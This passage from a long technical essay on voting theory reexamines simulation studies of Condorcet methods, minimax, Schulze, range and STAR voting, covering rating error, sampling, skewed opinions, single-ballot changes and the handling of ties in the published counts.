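Some other figures in the same study can't be right as printed. Darlington also tried a method that chose the finalist whose smallest margin over a loser was larger. With 20 candidates and unrounded error, he reports that quasi-Borda chose the more central finalist 49% of the time and this other method 46%. When the two methods agreed, they were right 66% of the time. When they disagreed, exactly one was right, so their overall success rates must average more than 50%. The percentages in the table above show no such contradiction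 and change smoothly from one condition to the next.

### Simulations that favour rating rules

The best-known case for range voting comes from simulations by the mathematician Warren Smith. He measured Bayesian regret, which is the average utility of the best candidate minus that of the elected one. Dividing a rule's regret by the regret of a random winner and subtracting the result from 1 gives voter satisfaction efficiency. These are the results for honest voters, as reported by Shentrup, in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*:

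| Rule | 5 candidates, 20 voters, random utilities | 5 candidates, 50 voters, two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Borda | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Approval | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Condorcet-LR | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| Hare | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 62.3% |

Condorcet-LR ("least reversal") elects the candidate who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest reversed pairwise preferences. It is the same rule as SSMD, which elected the hidden winner far less often than minimax did in Darlington's 2016 studies. The choice between the two rules affects only elections without a Condorcet winner, but these are common with random utilities.

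Shentrup explains that one setting in Smith's simulation controls voters' "ignorance", which makes them act as though they liked a candidate more or less than they would if properly informed. Smith tried 720 combinations of settings. *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* reports that range voting remained the best at every level of ignorance, but gives no figures with that statement. Shentrup doesn't give the level of ignorance behind the two columns above. If voters reported their exact utilities, range voting would score 100%, so the three to five points it loses must come from stretched ballots, ignorance or both.

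Range voting's lead is unsurprising, since the target is the highest average utility and the rule adds up voters' estimates of utility. Its lead when voters are ignorant is more informative, and the averaging argument makes it believable. But without figures for each level of ignorance, readers can't tell whether the lead stays wide or nearly vanishes.

Olson's 2003 study, *Simulation Of Various Voting Models for Close Elections*, varies the size of the error. Each voter had an independent random preference between −1 and 1 for every candidate. The program then added a random positive or negative error, whose maximum size ranged from 0 to 2, and moved any result outside the scale to the nearest end. The runs with error had 1,000 voters and between 2 and 99 candidates.

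The rated rules reliably produced the happiest voters, but Olson found that Condorcet voting got worse most slowly as error grew. Plurality, Hare and Borda were especially sensitive to error. By contrast, Borda did well in Laslier's tests, where voters shared one true ranking and made their mistakes in separate pairwise comparisons.

The arithmetic for two candidates shows how a rated rule can lead while a majority rule degrades more slowly. With the maximum error of 2, exactly half of all ratings end up at one end of the scale, whatever the true preference. If a voter's ratings of both candidates reach the same end, they tie, and the voter has no preference to express. For a large electorate with preferences spread evenly between −1 and 1, voter satisfaction efficiency works out as follows:

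| Rule | No error | Maximum error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 100% | 35% |
| Majority vote | 82% | 33% |

Range voting stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 18 points to 2. Both rules lose most of their value, and adding voters doesn't help. In a random society all candidates are equally popular on average, so the true differences between their mean ratings shrink with 1/√*n*, at the same rate as the error. In a spatial model, a candidate near the centre keeps the same lead however many people vote, so the error in the mean becomes negligible as the electorate grows. Olson's model is therefore a harsh test of range voting in large electorates.

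In the summary in *Simulation Of Elections*, Olson recommends rated voting as the best method when votes are "honest and accurate".

### Error in polls is not error in ratings

The strongest evidence for STAR comes from *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023). They simulated 10,000 elections with six candidates and 5,001 voters, with the voters in clusters instead of a single normal distribution. STAR and a version of minimax restricted to the Smith set had the highest voter satisfaction efficiency.

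Wolk and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 5% to the opinion polls, which affects what voters believe about each candidate's chances of winning. The voters still know exactly how satisfied they would be with each candidate, and those who vote naively stretch these utilities to the 0–5 scale. The results were broadly similar when the simulations were repeated with perfect polls, with 3, 9 and 12 candidates, and with other models of the electorate. None of these checks made voters misjudge the candidates, so the results don't show how the rules perform when ratings are noisy.

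Wolk directs an organisation that advocates some of the methods in the comparison, as disclosed in the paper. Jameson Quinn began work on the model before his STAR activism, and he had expected it to favour methods like majority judgment. His early simulations in 2017 helped to settle STAR's scale, because outcomes improved considerably when shorter scales were extended to 0–5 but only a little with longer ones. With rating error, a finer scale should add even less, since rounding to whole numbers produces an error of only 0.29 points and misjudgement may produce a much larger one.

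An interactive simulator, *A Satisficing Voter Model*, adds the missing kind of error. A voter's perceived utility for a candidate is

$$\tilde{u} = t\,u + (1-t)\,\eta$$

where *u* is the true utility, η is random noise with the same mean and spread as the utilities, and *t* is the voter's knowledge, from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0.5, error and truth have equal weight, which in Darlington's usual model would mean a σ of a little under 1. The simulator stretches the perceived utilities to a 0–5 ballot for range voting and STAR, and measures the result with the true utilities.

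One of its default settings could determine which rule performs better. In a separate runoff after plurality or approval voting, voters choose between the two finalists using their true utilities, because they are assumed to have had time to study both. STAR's runoff uses the original ballots, including their errors. Switching this setting off allows a comparison of the counting rules alone.

### Claims that depend on exact or honest ratings

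Range voting still ranks first under independent error when the target is the candidate with the highest average rating. It probably also ranks first when the target is the most central candidate in a round electorate, though the evidence for that is the calculation for P and Q, not a published simulation with ten candidates. But it loses its near-perfect scores, which require voters who know their own preferences precisely. Olson's largest error would cut its efficiency to about a third.

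Majority judgment's heavy losses to majority rule also depend on exact ratings. With σ = 1, majority rule wins only 55% to 59% of their disagreements, which is a weak reason to reject majority judgment. But majority judgment still trailed majority rule in every condition with error, so the results give little support to the claim that taking a median protects an election from voters' mistakes.

Wolk and colleagues did not test whether STAR keeps its high position when voters misjudge candidates. There is reason to expect that it would, because large independent errors make majority votes follow average ratings, so STAR's runoff should then usually elect the candidate with the highest score. But stretching ballots to fill the rating scale amplifies the errors of nearly indifferent voters, and a spatial simulation would have to measure how much this worsens STAR's results.

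All these results also assume that voters report what they believe. When voters exaggerate, Shentrup's figures for range voting fall to 79% and 77%. Exaggeration doesn't average out as independent errors do, because voters exaggerate on purpose and in a consistent direction.

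## Hiding the winner by sampling, skewed opinions or small moves

A Condorcet winner can also disappear when nobody misjudges a candidate, because some of the winner's supporters stay home, opinions are lopsided, or voters change their minds slightly from one week to the next. Darlington simulated all three cases.

### Sampling

In Studies 3 and 7, Darlington's program generated a population of 200 voters and let a random 75 of them vote. It kept only the trials in which the population had a Condorcet winner and the 75 voters did not. It then checked whether each rule picked the population's winner from the 75 ballots. The sampling can represent turnout or changes of mind, since a voter's ballot on election day is one draw from all the ballots she might have cast that week.

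A sample this small can reverse a close race by chance. If a candidate leads a rival by 10 votes among the 200 voters, the expected lead among the 75 sampled is under 4 votes, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the rival wins that race in roughly 29% of samples.

Study 3 had ten candidates and 100,000 trials. These success rates come from the raw counts:

| Rule | Trials in which it found the population's winner | As a percentage of minimax-T2's successes |
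|---|---|---|
| Minimax-T2 | 47.9% | 100 |
| Schulze | 44.3% | 92.5 |
| Coombs | 39.2% | 81.8 |
| SSSMD | 32.1% | 66.9 |
| SSMD | 32.0% | 66.8 |
| Hare | 23.6% | 49.2 |
| Plurality | 22.2% | 46.3 |
| Approval | 10.1% | 21.1 |
| Copeland | 1.8% | 3.8 |

Ties account for nearly all of Schulze's deficit. Hare's success rate is the same as in the rating-error study, but minimax-T2's rose from 34% to 48%, perhaps because the sampling did less damage than the rating error. The spatial model only supplied the voters here, and the target was the candidate whom the larger group preferred, so these results should also interest people who distrust distance from the centre as a measure of quality.

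Study 7 compared minimax-T2 with Kemeny using four candidates, and Kemeny had only 47% as many successes, which is hard to believe. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) notes that minimax and Kemeny always agree with three candidates, barring ties. Adding a fourth candidate who loses to the other three changes this only if minimax elects that candidate, as in the park village, which is very rare. The two rules can also differ when all four candidates are in the cycle, but Darlington counts 18,690 trials in which minimax-T2 was right and Kemeny confidently elected someone else. His nine counts for this study should also add up to 100,000, but they total 137,260. The Kemeny counts for Studies 6 and 8 have the same problem, totaling 121,231 and 136,988. Until someone reruns these studies, they are poor evidence against Kemeny.

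### A likelihood argument for minimax

If the ballots are a random sample, we can choose a winner statistically, without simulation. For each candidate, we can measure how well the ballots fit a population in which that candidate is the Condorcet winner. Darlington based a voting rule on this idea, called constrained multinomial optimization (CMO).

Suppose *n* people vote, and *f* of them cast a particular ranking *i*. A hypothetical population gives that ranking a share *h*. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of drawing these ballots from that population with the probability of drawing them from a population that matches them exactly:

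$$LR = \exp\left(\sum_i f_i \ln\frac{h_i}{f_i/n}\right)$$

The ratio runs from 0 to 1. For each candidate, CMO considers the populations in which that candidate is the Condorcet winner and finds the one with the highest ratio. It then elects the candidate with the highest of these ratios.

Green-Armytage's cycle of 100 voters makes a convenient example. It has 35 voters who rank the candidates A, B, C, 33 who rank them B, C, A, and 32 who rank them C, A, B. To test candidate A:

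1. Find A's largest loss, which is 35–65 against C.
2. Adjust the population until that race is a tie, keeping the proportions within each side. The 35% who prefer A to C become 50%. The other two groups shrink from 33% and 32% to 25.4% and 24.6%.
3. Check A's other race. A now beats B by 74.6% to 25.4%, so A loses to nobody and one more vote would make A the Condorcet winner.
4. Calculate the ratio. Its logarithm is 35 ln(0.50/0.35) + 65 ln(0.50/0.65), or −4.57, so the ratio is 0.0104.

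If A still lost a race at the third step, we would take the largest remaining loss and repeat the adjustment. In this example, one step is enough for every candidate:

| Candidate | Largest loss | Margin | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35–65 | 30 | 0.0104 |
| B | 33–67 | 34 | 0.0027 |
| C | 32–68 | 36 | 0.0013 |

CMO elects A, as minimax does. In the park village, where D loses every race by one vote, D's ratio is 0.9992, and every other candidate's is below one in 600 trillion. (Anyone checking the village calculation should note that Darlington prints the final subtraction the wrong way round, though his answer is right.)

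The two rules agree because the first step uses only the totals from the candidate's worst race. If *W* voters prefer the candidate and *L* prefer the opponent, the formula reduces to

$$\ln LR = W\ln\frac{W+L}{2W} + L\ln\frac{W+L}{2L} \approx -\frac{(L-W)^2}{2(W+L)}$$

When every voter ranks every candidate, *W* + *L* is the same in every race, so the ratio depends only on the margin. The candidate with the highest ratio is then the one with the smallest worst loss, which makes the first step of CMO identical to minimax.

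Incomplete ballots could lead the two rules to elect different candidates, because losing by 10 votes in a race with 40 participants is stronger evidence than losing by 10 in a race with 70. To see how often this happens, Darlington ran about five million elections without a Condorcet winner, in which voters could give two candidates the same rating. Excluding ties for first place, minimax and the one-step version of CMO elected the same candidate every time.

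The later steps seldom matter either. In 50,000 four-candidate paradoxes with 75 voters and complete ballots, one step settled all but 546, or about 1%, and some of those 546 would have had the same winner after further steps. (The 99.994% agreement that Darlington reports also counts the elections that had a Condorcet winner.)

### How far the argument goes

Darlington cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma to call CMO the "optimum test" for sampled ballots, but the lemma is about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. "A is the Condorcet winner" covers infinitely many populations, and CMO scores A by the population that best fits the sample. It ignores how many others fit and whether these populations are plausible. Knowing that voters form a round cloud, for example, would give further evidence about which candidate is near the centre.

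More generally, no Condorcet-consistent rule can be a maximum-likelihood rule for choosing the winner from independent votes. A maximum-likelihood rule ordinarily assumes that each possible true winner gives every ballot a fixed probability. If voters are independent, the likelihoods from two groups of voters multiply, so a candidate who is the most likely winner in each group is also the most likely winner in both together. According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 that a rule without this consistency cannot be a maximum-likelihood rule for independent votes. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* recounts that Young and Levenglick had shown in 1978 that no Condorcet-consistent rule has this property.

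An example from Darlington's 2016 paper shows minimax failing the test. The first group has 18 voters and the second has 25:

| | A | B | C | D | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss in the first group | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Largest loss in the second group | 5 | 9 | 7 | 9 | A |
| Largest loss in both together | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | C |

B, C and D form a cycle in each group, but the cycles run in opposite directions and mostly cancel out when the groups merge, while A's losses add up. CMO elects the same three winners, which is possible because it may choose a different best-fitting population for the first group, the second group and the two combined.

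Electing C from the merged ballots seems reasonable, since C is one vote short of being the Condorcet winner. The example is therefore only a weak objection to minimax as a voting rule. But it shows that "maximum likelihood" means something weaker here than usual, so CMO's close agreement with minimax is weaker support for minimax.

### Are voters independent draws?

CMO also requires every eligible voter to decide independently whether to vote, which Darlington himself calls a "questionable" assumption. Some failures of independence do not change the winner. If people turned out in pairs who always voted alike, the ballots would contain half as much information as they seem to, so the logarithm of every candidate's ratio would be halved and the same candidate would still come first.

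Turnout that differs between camps is worse. Suppose that in the 100-voter cycle everyone in the first two groups voted, but only 32 of the 70 people who rank the candidates C, A, B did. C would then be the first choice of 70 out of 138 eligible voters, an absolute majority, yet CMO rates C the least likely winner of the three. A larger electorate would not correct this, because the same proportion of that camp would stay at home.

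Unrepresentative sampling seems to have hidden the Condorcet winner in a survey of Peru's 2011 presidential election. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, reconstructed voters' rankings of parties or candidates from national surveys of 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents each. They found a paradox only in the Peruvian election. To measure the effect of chance, they drew 10,000 new samples with replacement from each survey's respondents. About 26% of the Peruvian samples had no transitive order of the candidates. After they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented political groups, none of the 10,000 samples had a paradox, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them.

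The Peruvian cycle therefore seems to have come from the survey's mix of respondents. Drawing respondents independently could not reveal that, because each new sample inherited the bias of the original. The weights can also make cycles more common, as in the Croatian election of 2007, where they raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11.4%.

Chance alone rarely produced a cycle in surveys of this size. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, Barbaro and Kurella found none in any of the 10,000 samples. Elections without a Condorcet winner are far more common in small groups. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. The online polls that did have a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Sampling luck would produce a difference in this direction, but so would tied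 races, which are common when few people vote. About 26% of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, ten times the rate in Darlington's model with 75 voters and ten candidates, so a normal distribution of voters probably describes many of these polls poorly.

Independence is even less plausible for changes of mind. If people changed their minds independently, the changes would mostly cancel out and the polls would hardly move. Darlington supports using sampling to model these changes by pointing out that daily polls often move more than random fluctuation can explain, but such swings suggest that many voters are reacting to the same news. To simulate that, a program would have to shift a whole block of voters in the same direction.

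### Skewed opinions

Study 9 skews the positions of voters and candidates. The program draws them from a normal distribution on two issues and checks that there is a Condorcet winner. It then replaces every position *x* with *e* to the power *x*. The new positions follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on one side, as personal incomes do. Darlington kept the trials in which this change produced a paradox, about one in 250.

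The transformation keeps everyone in the same order on each issue but changes who is close to whom. A voter at 0 is closer to a candidate at 0.9 than to one at −1. Afterwards the voter is at 1 and the candidates are at 2.46 and 0.37, so the voter now prefers the second candidate.

In 100,000 trials, minimax-T2 found the original winner 74,469 times and Schulze 73,880 times. These success rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so the study shows mainly that the two rules perform almost equally well with this kind of skew. Darlington calls minimax-T2's margin "enormous" based on the 1,057 trials in which only one rule succeeded. Minimax-T2 was that rule in 823 of them (78%) and Schulze in 234.

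Study 9 also has the least convincing target of the hidden-winner tests. Carelessness and low turnout can keep a rightful winner from office, but a voter in a lopsided electorate has not made a mistake. If the voter at 0 is the median voter on a single issue, the transformation replaces one Condorcet winner with another, whom a majority now prefers. Calling the first one the "true winner" assumes that the symmetric positions are more real than the skewed ones. The simulation generates the symmetric positions first, but actual voters have no such earlier positions.

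### Small moves after the election

Darlington's moving-voters experiment starts from a paradox and works forwards, following Young's remark that an officeholder should keep majority support throughout the term. The steps were:

1. Generate 75 voters and ten candidates on two issues, and keep the election if it has no Condorcet winner.
2. Apply each rule and record its winner.
3. Move every voter slightly at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each issue, and hold the head-to-head races again. The candidates stay where they are.
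4. If a Condorcet winner appears, that candidate is the target. Otherwise move the voters again, up to five times in all, and abandon the trial if there is still no winner.

The program ran until 100,000 trials had produced a target. Darlington's counts, as percentages, were:

| Rule | Hit | Miss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (with its tie-breaker) | 73.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Schulze | 68.0 | 21.9 | 10.2 |
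| SSMD | 51.7 | 5.2 | 43.0 |
| Black | 47.9 | 52.1 | – |
| Coombs | 46.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Hare | 27.5 | 72.5 | – |
| Plurality | 19.7 | 70.2 | 10.1 |
| Approval | 10.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Copeland | 2.1 | 0.3 | 97.6 |

SSSMD scored almost exactly the same as SSMD. Black, Coombs and Hare have no ties because the program broke theirs at random.

About two-thirds of the trials are missing from this table because no Condorcet winner had appeared after five moves. Five moves add up to a standard deviation of only 0.022, while the voters are spread with a standard deviation of 1. In a race between two candidates near the centre, only about half a voter on average changes sides over the five moves. A winner can therefore emerge within five moves only if some candidate was already within a vote or so of winning every race. Minimax elects that kind of candidate, so dropping the other trials removed the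 elections in which its advantage was least certain.

Darlington recognised the problem and ran another 100,000 trials in which the voters kept moving until a Condorcet winner appeared. The median was 14 moves per voter, the longest trial took 2,939, and 12,023 trials took more than 100. He reports that minimax was again the clear winner but gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much of minimax's lead depended on the abandoned trials. He left the experiment out of later versions to keep the paper from growing longer.

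The second run still stops at the first Condorcet winner to appear, which will usually be a candidate who needed few votes to change, and this also favours minimax. Young's remark is about a whole term in office, so a closer test would move the voters for a fixed period and measure how much of that time each rule's winner was the Condorcet winner. It could also move all the voters together by a shared random amount. When 75 voters move independently, their moves largely cancel out and the centre of the electorate stays almost still, but a shared shift could move it towards a different candidate.

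## Hiding the winner by changing one ballot

In Study 10 of 2016, Darlington hid the winner by changing one ballot. Each trial ran as follows:

1. Generate 75 voters and ten candidates on two issues, and keep the election if it has a Condorcet winner.
2. Pick at random one of the voters who rank that candidate first.
3. Move the candidate from first place to last on that ballot, and leave the other nine in the same order.
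4. Keep the trial only if nobody now wins every head-to-head race.
5. Apply minimax-T2 and Schulze, and check whether each elects the original winner.

Step 4 also drops elections where the change makes a rival the Condorcet winner, but minimax and Schulze would both elect that rival.

Darlington counted 100,000 trials, with ties as failures:

| | Schulze succeeded | Schulze failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
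| Minimax-T2 succeeded | 69,080 | 11,440 | 80,520 |
| Minimax-T2 failed | 2,175 | 17,305 | 19,480 |
| Total | 71,255 | 28,745 | 100,000 |

The task is easy because minimax depends on margins, not first places, and the margins here are favorable. He calls it "non-trivial" because the average candidate has only 7.5 first places, and the change turns one of the winner's first places into a last place.

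### Why the test suits minimax

With 75 complete rankings, the two vote counts in any race add up to 75, so every margin is odd. The original winner, W, won every race, so W's margins were all at least +1. Moving W from first to last on one ballot turns a vote for W into a vote against W in all nine races, which lowers each margin by 2. No margin can fall below −1, and at least one must reach −1, or W would still be the Condorcet winner. W's worst loss is therefore by exactly one vote.

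In an election without a Condorcet winner, every candidate loses at least one race, and the smallest possible loss is 1. No candidate can have a smaller worst loss than W, which means W has at least a share of first place under minimax in every trial, so all 19,480 failures of minimax-T2 come from its tie-breaker.

(With an even number of voters, the margins are even, and W's narrowest possible win, by 2, becomes a draw. W then never loses a race.)

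Three candidates are enough to show what the tie-breaker does. Suppose that after the change R beats W by 1, X beats R, and W beats X.

| X's margin over R | W's margin over X | Minimax-T2 | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | W | W |
| 1 | 3 | W | W and R tie |
| 3 | 1 | X | W and X tie |

In the second row, W and R both have a worst loss of 1. W's other margin is +3 and R's is +1, so minimax-T2 elects W. In the third row, X wins the same comparison, so minimax-T2 elects X instead of the hidden winner.

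A candidate is a Schulze winner if no rival has a stronger chain of wins to them than they have back to that rival. Under the definition in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026), a missing chain has strength 0, and there is always at least one winner.

The last step of any chain to W is a win over W, and every win over W is by 1, so no chain to W is stronger than 1. If W is in the Smith set, W has a chain of wins to every other candidate with a strength of at least 1, so W is always among Schulze's winners. If W is outside the Smith set, every member of the set beats W and no chain leads from W back to the set, so W cannot win.

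So Schulze elects the wrong candidate outright only when W has fallen out of the Smith set. This requires that W had beaten at least three candidates by a single vote each, and that those candidates form a cycle and beat everyone else. That should be rare, so nearly all of Schulze's failures were probably ties. Study 10 mainly compares a rule that has a tie-breaker with one that doesn't.

The 2,175 trials in which only Schulze succeeded don't fit this account. When minimax-T2 fails, some rival R also has a worst loss of 1 and does at least as well as W in the tie-break. If W is in the Smith set, R must be too, because an outsider loses to every member and so would have more losses than W. The reasoning about chains then applies to R as well, so Schulze ties R with W. If W is outside the Smith set, Schulze doesn't pick W. Either way, Schulze should never succeed alone. Perhaps the program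 resolved some of Schulze's ties, but Darlington mentions no such step.

Changing several ballots would make a harder test. If W drops from first to last on five ballots, each of its margins falls by 10, its worst loss can be anything from 1 to 9, and a rival with a smaller loss can win. In Study 10 only W loses votes, but the program could also redraw a few ballots at random, so that other candidates gain and lose votes too.

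### The park village

Darlington's village of 605 voters shows what happens when W falls out of the Smith set. Bird lovers rank the three park sites A, B, C; picnickers rank them B, C, A; and sports lovers rank them C, A, B. Candidate D comes first for about half of each group and last for the rest. Suppose that one sports lover then loses patience with D:

| Ranking | Voters before | Voters after |
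|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 101 | 101 |
| D, A, B, C | 101 | 101 |
| B, C, A, D | 101 | 101 |
| D, B, C, A | 101 | 101 |
| C, A, B, D | 100 | 101 |
| D, C, A, B | 101 | 100 |

Before the change, D beats each rival 303–302 and is the Condorcet winner. Afterwards, D loses to each of them 303–302. The races among the other three stay the same: A beats B by 201 votes, B beats C by 203, and C beats A by 201.

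Minimax still elects D. Under Schulze, A and B tie. Ranked pairs first accepts B's win over C. The next two wins, A over B and C over A, have equal margins, and accepting both would complete the cycle, so the rule elects A or B depending on which win it takes first. Of 21 well-known rules Darlington checked, only minimax, Young and Dodgson elect D.

### Measuring the smallest change

Darlington wants the winner to be whoever needs the smallest change to become the Condorcet winner, but a change can be measured in several ways. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) compares adding, removing and replacing voters. Adding voters who rank the candidate first gives minimax, since each added voter reduces all of that candidate's losing margins by 1. Removing voters gives the Young rule. Elkind and colleagues showed that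 replacing voters gives a different rule, which they call the voter replacement rule, and not the Young rule as earlier writers had claimed. Dodgson's rule counts swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots.

For the village, the four measures give:

| Change needed to become the Condorcet winner | Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New voters who rank the candidate first | Minimax | 202 | 202 | 204 | 2 |
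| Voters removed | Young | 202 | 202 | 204 | 2 |
| Voters who change their ballots | Voter replacement | 101 | 101 | 102 | 1 |
| Swaps of neighbouring names | Dodgson | 101 | 101 | 102 | 3 |

All four rules elect D by a wide margin, but they can disagree in other elections. Study 10 replaces one ballot, so it suits the voter replacement rule as well as minimax, because putting that ballot back always restores W as the Condorcet winner. Dodgson's rule could do worse, because if W loses three races by one vote each, W needs at least three swaps, while a rival who loses a single race by three votes may need only two.

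Darlington regards Dodgson's measure as the weakest of these. Suppose A, B and C are similar liberals and D is a conservative. Changing a ballot from A, B, C, D to D, A, B, C takes three swaps of adjacent candidates, and so does changing it to C, B, A, D. Dodgson's measure therefore treats the two changes as equal, though the first reverses the voter's politics and the second only reorders similar candidates.

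He also shows how weak candidates can distort Dodgson's count. Ten voters rank six candidates A, B, C, D, E, F; eight rank them B, C, D, E, F, A; and seven rank them C, D, E, F, A, B. To become the Condorcet winner, A needs 12 swaps, B needs 5 and C needs 6, so Dodgson's rule elects B. Every voter prefers C to D, E and F, but if those three are removed, A needs only 3 swaps and wins, while B and C still need 5 and 6. (Darlington prints 7 instead of 6 for C in the second count.) Minimax elects A with or without D, E and F, because A's worst loss is by 5 votes, against 9 for B and 11 for C.

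The Young rule lacks this fault, and its results are probably close to those of minimax. But its winner can be hard to compute, as can the voter replacement rule's. Darlington adds that outsiders can't check a Young or Dodgson count without seeing every ballot, but they can check minimax from the totals of the two-way races.

### Should D win?

In each race against D, 303 voters prefer the rival. If A wins, 403 voters would prefer C. Darlington imagines a protest group forming behind each candidate who beat the winner, and argues that the best choice keeps the largest group as small as possible. Young made a similar point in 1977, calling the minimax winner the "most stable against overthrow".

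Holliday (2024) explains in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* that if a minimax winner loses to some rival, a third candidate must beat that rival by at least as much. A's supporters can complain that A beat D by 1, but C beat A by 201, so the same argument gives a far stronger reason to replace A with C.

Several criteria that many theorists accept count against D. D loses every race, and more than half the voters rank D last. If every voter reversed their ranking, D would win every race by one vote, so minimax would name D both best and worst. D also loses to A alone but wins under minimax once B and C enter, even though no voter ranks D between any two of the three. Tideman calls such a group clones. Darlington objects to the label, because voters who saw A, B and C as nearly identical would not prefer one to another by two to one.

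In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) presents his rule as a small modification of minimax that removes these faults. He cites simulations by Wright in which the two rules agreed in almost 99% of instances.

D's losses are so narrow that the village is a poor test of the principle. A single vote could easily be an accident, and D was as close to winning every race as to losing every race. Borda, which averages over all the races, hardly separates the candidates, with scores of 909 for B, 908 for A, 907 for C and 906 for D. But the argument from minimum change doesn't require a near-tie. Suppose there are 600 voters in three equal camps, and 240 of them rank D first while 360 rank D last. D now loses every race by 120 votes, and the cycle has margins of 200. Making D the Condorcet winner takes 61 changed ballots, against 101 for anyone else, so minimax still elects D even though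 three fifths of the voters rank D last. Ballot mistakes can't plausibly explain a majority that large, so defending D here requires the argument about protest groups.

### Darlington's change to Smith/minimax

In a later version of *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, Darlington wrote that one of minimax's most serious anomalies is that it can elect a candidate who loses every two-way race. He recommended Smith/minimax, which chooses only from the Smith set. Two simulations compared it with ordinary minimax in four-candidate elections. The winner with the higher mean rating counted as better, and the program ran until the two rules had disagreed 1,000 times.

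| Voters | Elections generated | Disagreements in which Smith/minimax chose the better winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Just over 1 million | 849 of 1,000 |
| 25 | Almost 46 million | 752 of 1,000 |

The result with five voters must depend on how the program handled ties. With four candidates, the rules can differ only if three form a cycle and all beat the fourth, D. For D to win minimax without a tie, D's worst loss must be smaller than every margin in the cycle, so each of those margins must be at least 3. With five voters, that means three results of 4–1 or better, which require at least 12 votes on the winning sides. But a complete ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so five ballots supply at most ten. D can therefore only tie with a member of the cycle, and the minimax-T2 tie-breaker would then reject D, who has three losses while the other candidate has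 one. The figure of 849 shows that an arbitrary choice among tied candidates can be a bad one, but it is not evidence against minimax-T2.

The same counting shows that D needs at least nine voters to win outright, so the run with 25 voters can include real disagreements and may also include ties. Its result makes sense for voters drawn from a round cloud, where losing to three rivals, even narrowly, suggests that a candidate is farther from the centre than they are. That reasoning doesn't apply to the village, where the three camps are real and no candidate stands at a common centre.

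Study 10 supports the opposite conclusion. When its hidden winner falls out of the Smith set, Smith/minimax can never elect them, while minimax-T2 sometimes does. Restricting the choice to the Smith set changes nothing when the hidden winner stays in it, so Study 10 can only count against the restriction. Its design also guarantees minimax at least a tie. Either way, the practical difference is tiny, since Smith/minimax and minimax-T2 disagreed about once in 46,000 elections with 25 voters.

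Darlington also loses an argument because of the restriction. In 2016 he used the village to dismiss 18 rules, including Schulze and ranked pairs, because they reject D. With the restriction, his own recommended rule also rejects D, so his remaining reasons to prefer it to Schulze and ranked pairs are simplicity, ties and the simulations.

It has another drawback, which appears when two voters are added to the village. Before they vote, Smith/minimax excludes D and finds A and B tied with a worst loss of 201. It elects B on the tie-breaker, because B's largest win is by 203 and A's is by 201. The two new voters both rank the candidates B, D, A, C. D now beats A and C by 1 vote each, which brings D into the Smith set. D's only loss is to B, by 3, while B still loses to A by 199. So D wins the election, and B loses it because two more people voted and ranked B first.

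Under unrestricted minimax, a new voter who ranks the winner first can't make that candidate lose. The new ballot shrinks all of the winner's losses by 1, and no rival's worst loss can shrink by more. Theorists call this property positive involvement. Schulze and ranked pairs lack it.

Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proved that no rule can meet all four of these conditions: always elect a Condorcet winner, never elect a candidate who loses every race, satisfy positive involvement, and let one extra voter settle any tie in favour of any of the tied candidates. Minimax fails only the second, as does minimax-T2, which Holliday calls leximax. Smith/minimax meets the second but fails positive involvement. In the paper that recommends Smith/minimax, Darlington treats it as a failure of monotonicity when a candidate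 loses because new voters rank them first. He considers monotonicity particularly important and counts minimax's freedom from such failures as one of its main advantages, but Smith/minimax doesn't have that advantage.

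## Scoring the rules: ties, denominators and chance

In each trial of the 2016 studies, minimax-T2 and the rival rule could each find the target, elect someone else or tie. Darlington printed the counts for all nine combinations, so readers can score the trials differently than he did. These are the counts for Schulze in the rating-error study with ten candidates:

| | Schulze hit | Schulze missed | Schulze tied |
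|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-T2 hit | 29,068 | 1,756 | 3,457 |
| Minimax-T2 missed | 1,620 | 57,647 | 6,452 |
| Minimax-T2 tied | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax-T2 and Schulze both succeeded or both failed in most of the 100,000 trials, so Darlington compared them on the 6,833 in which only one succeeded. Minimax-T2 succeeded in 5,213 of those, or 76%. But in 3,457 of the 5,213, Schulze had tied rather than elected the wrong candidate. Darlington counts a tie as a failure, and he didn't record whether the target was among the tied candidates.

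### Ties

Minimax-T2 has a tie-breaker, and Darlington gave Schulze none. Leaving out the trials in which Schulze tied removes nearly all of minimax-T2's lead:

| Study | Only minimax-T2 right, Schulze wrong | Only minimax-T2 right, Schulze tied | Only Schulze right | Minimax-T2's share, counting ties | Minimax-T2's share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1,756 | 3,457 | 1,620 | 76% | 52% |
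| Sampling | 1,085 | 3,579 | 1,057 | 82% | 51% |
| Centrism | 1,221 | 4,148 | 1,160 | 82% | 51% |

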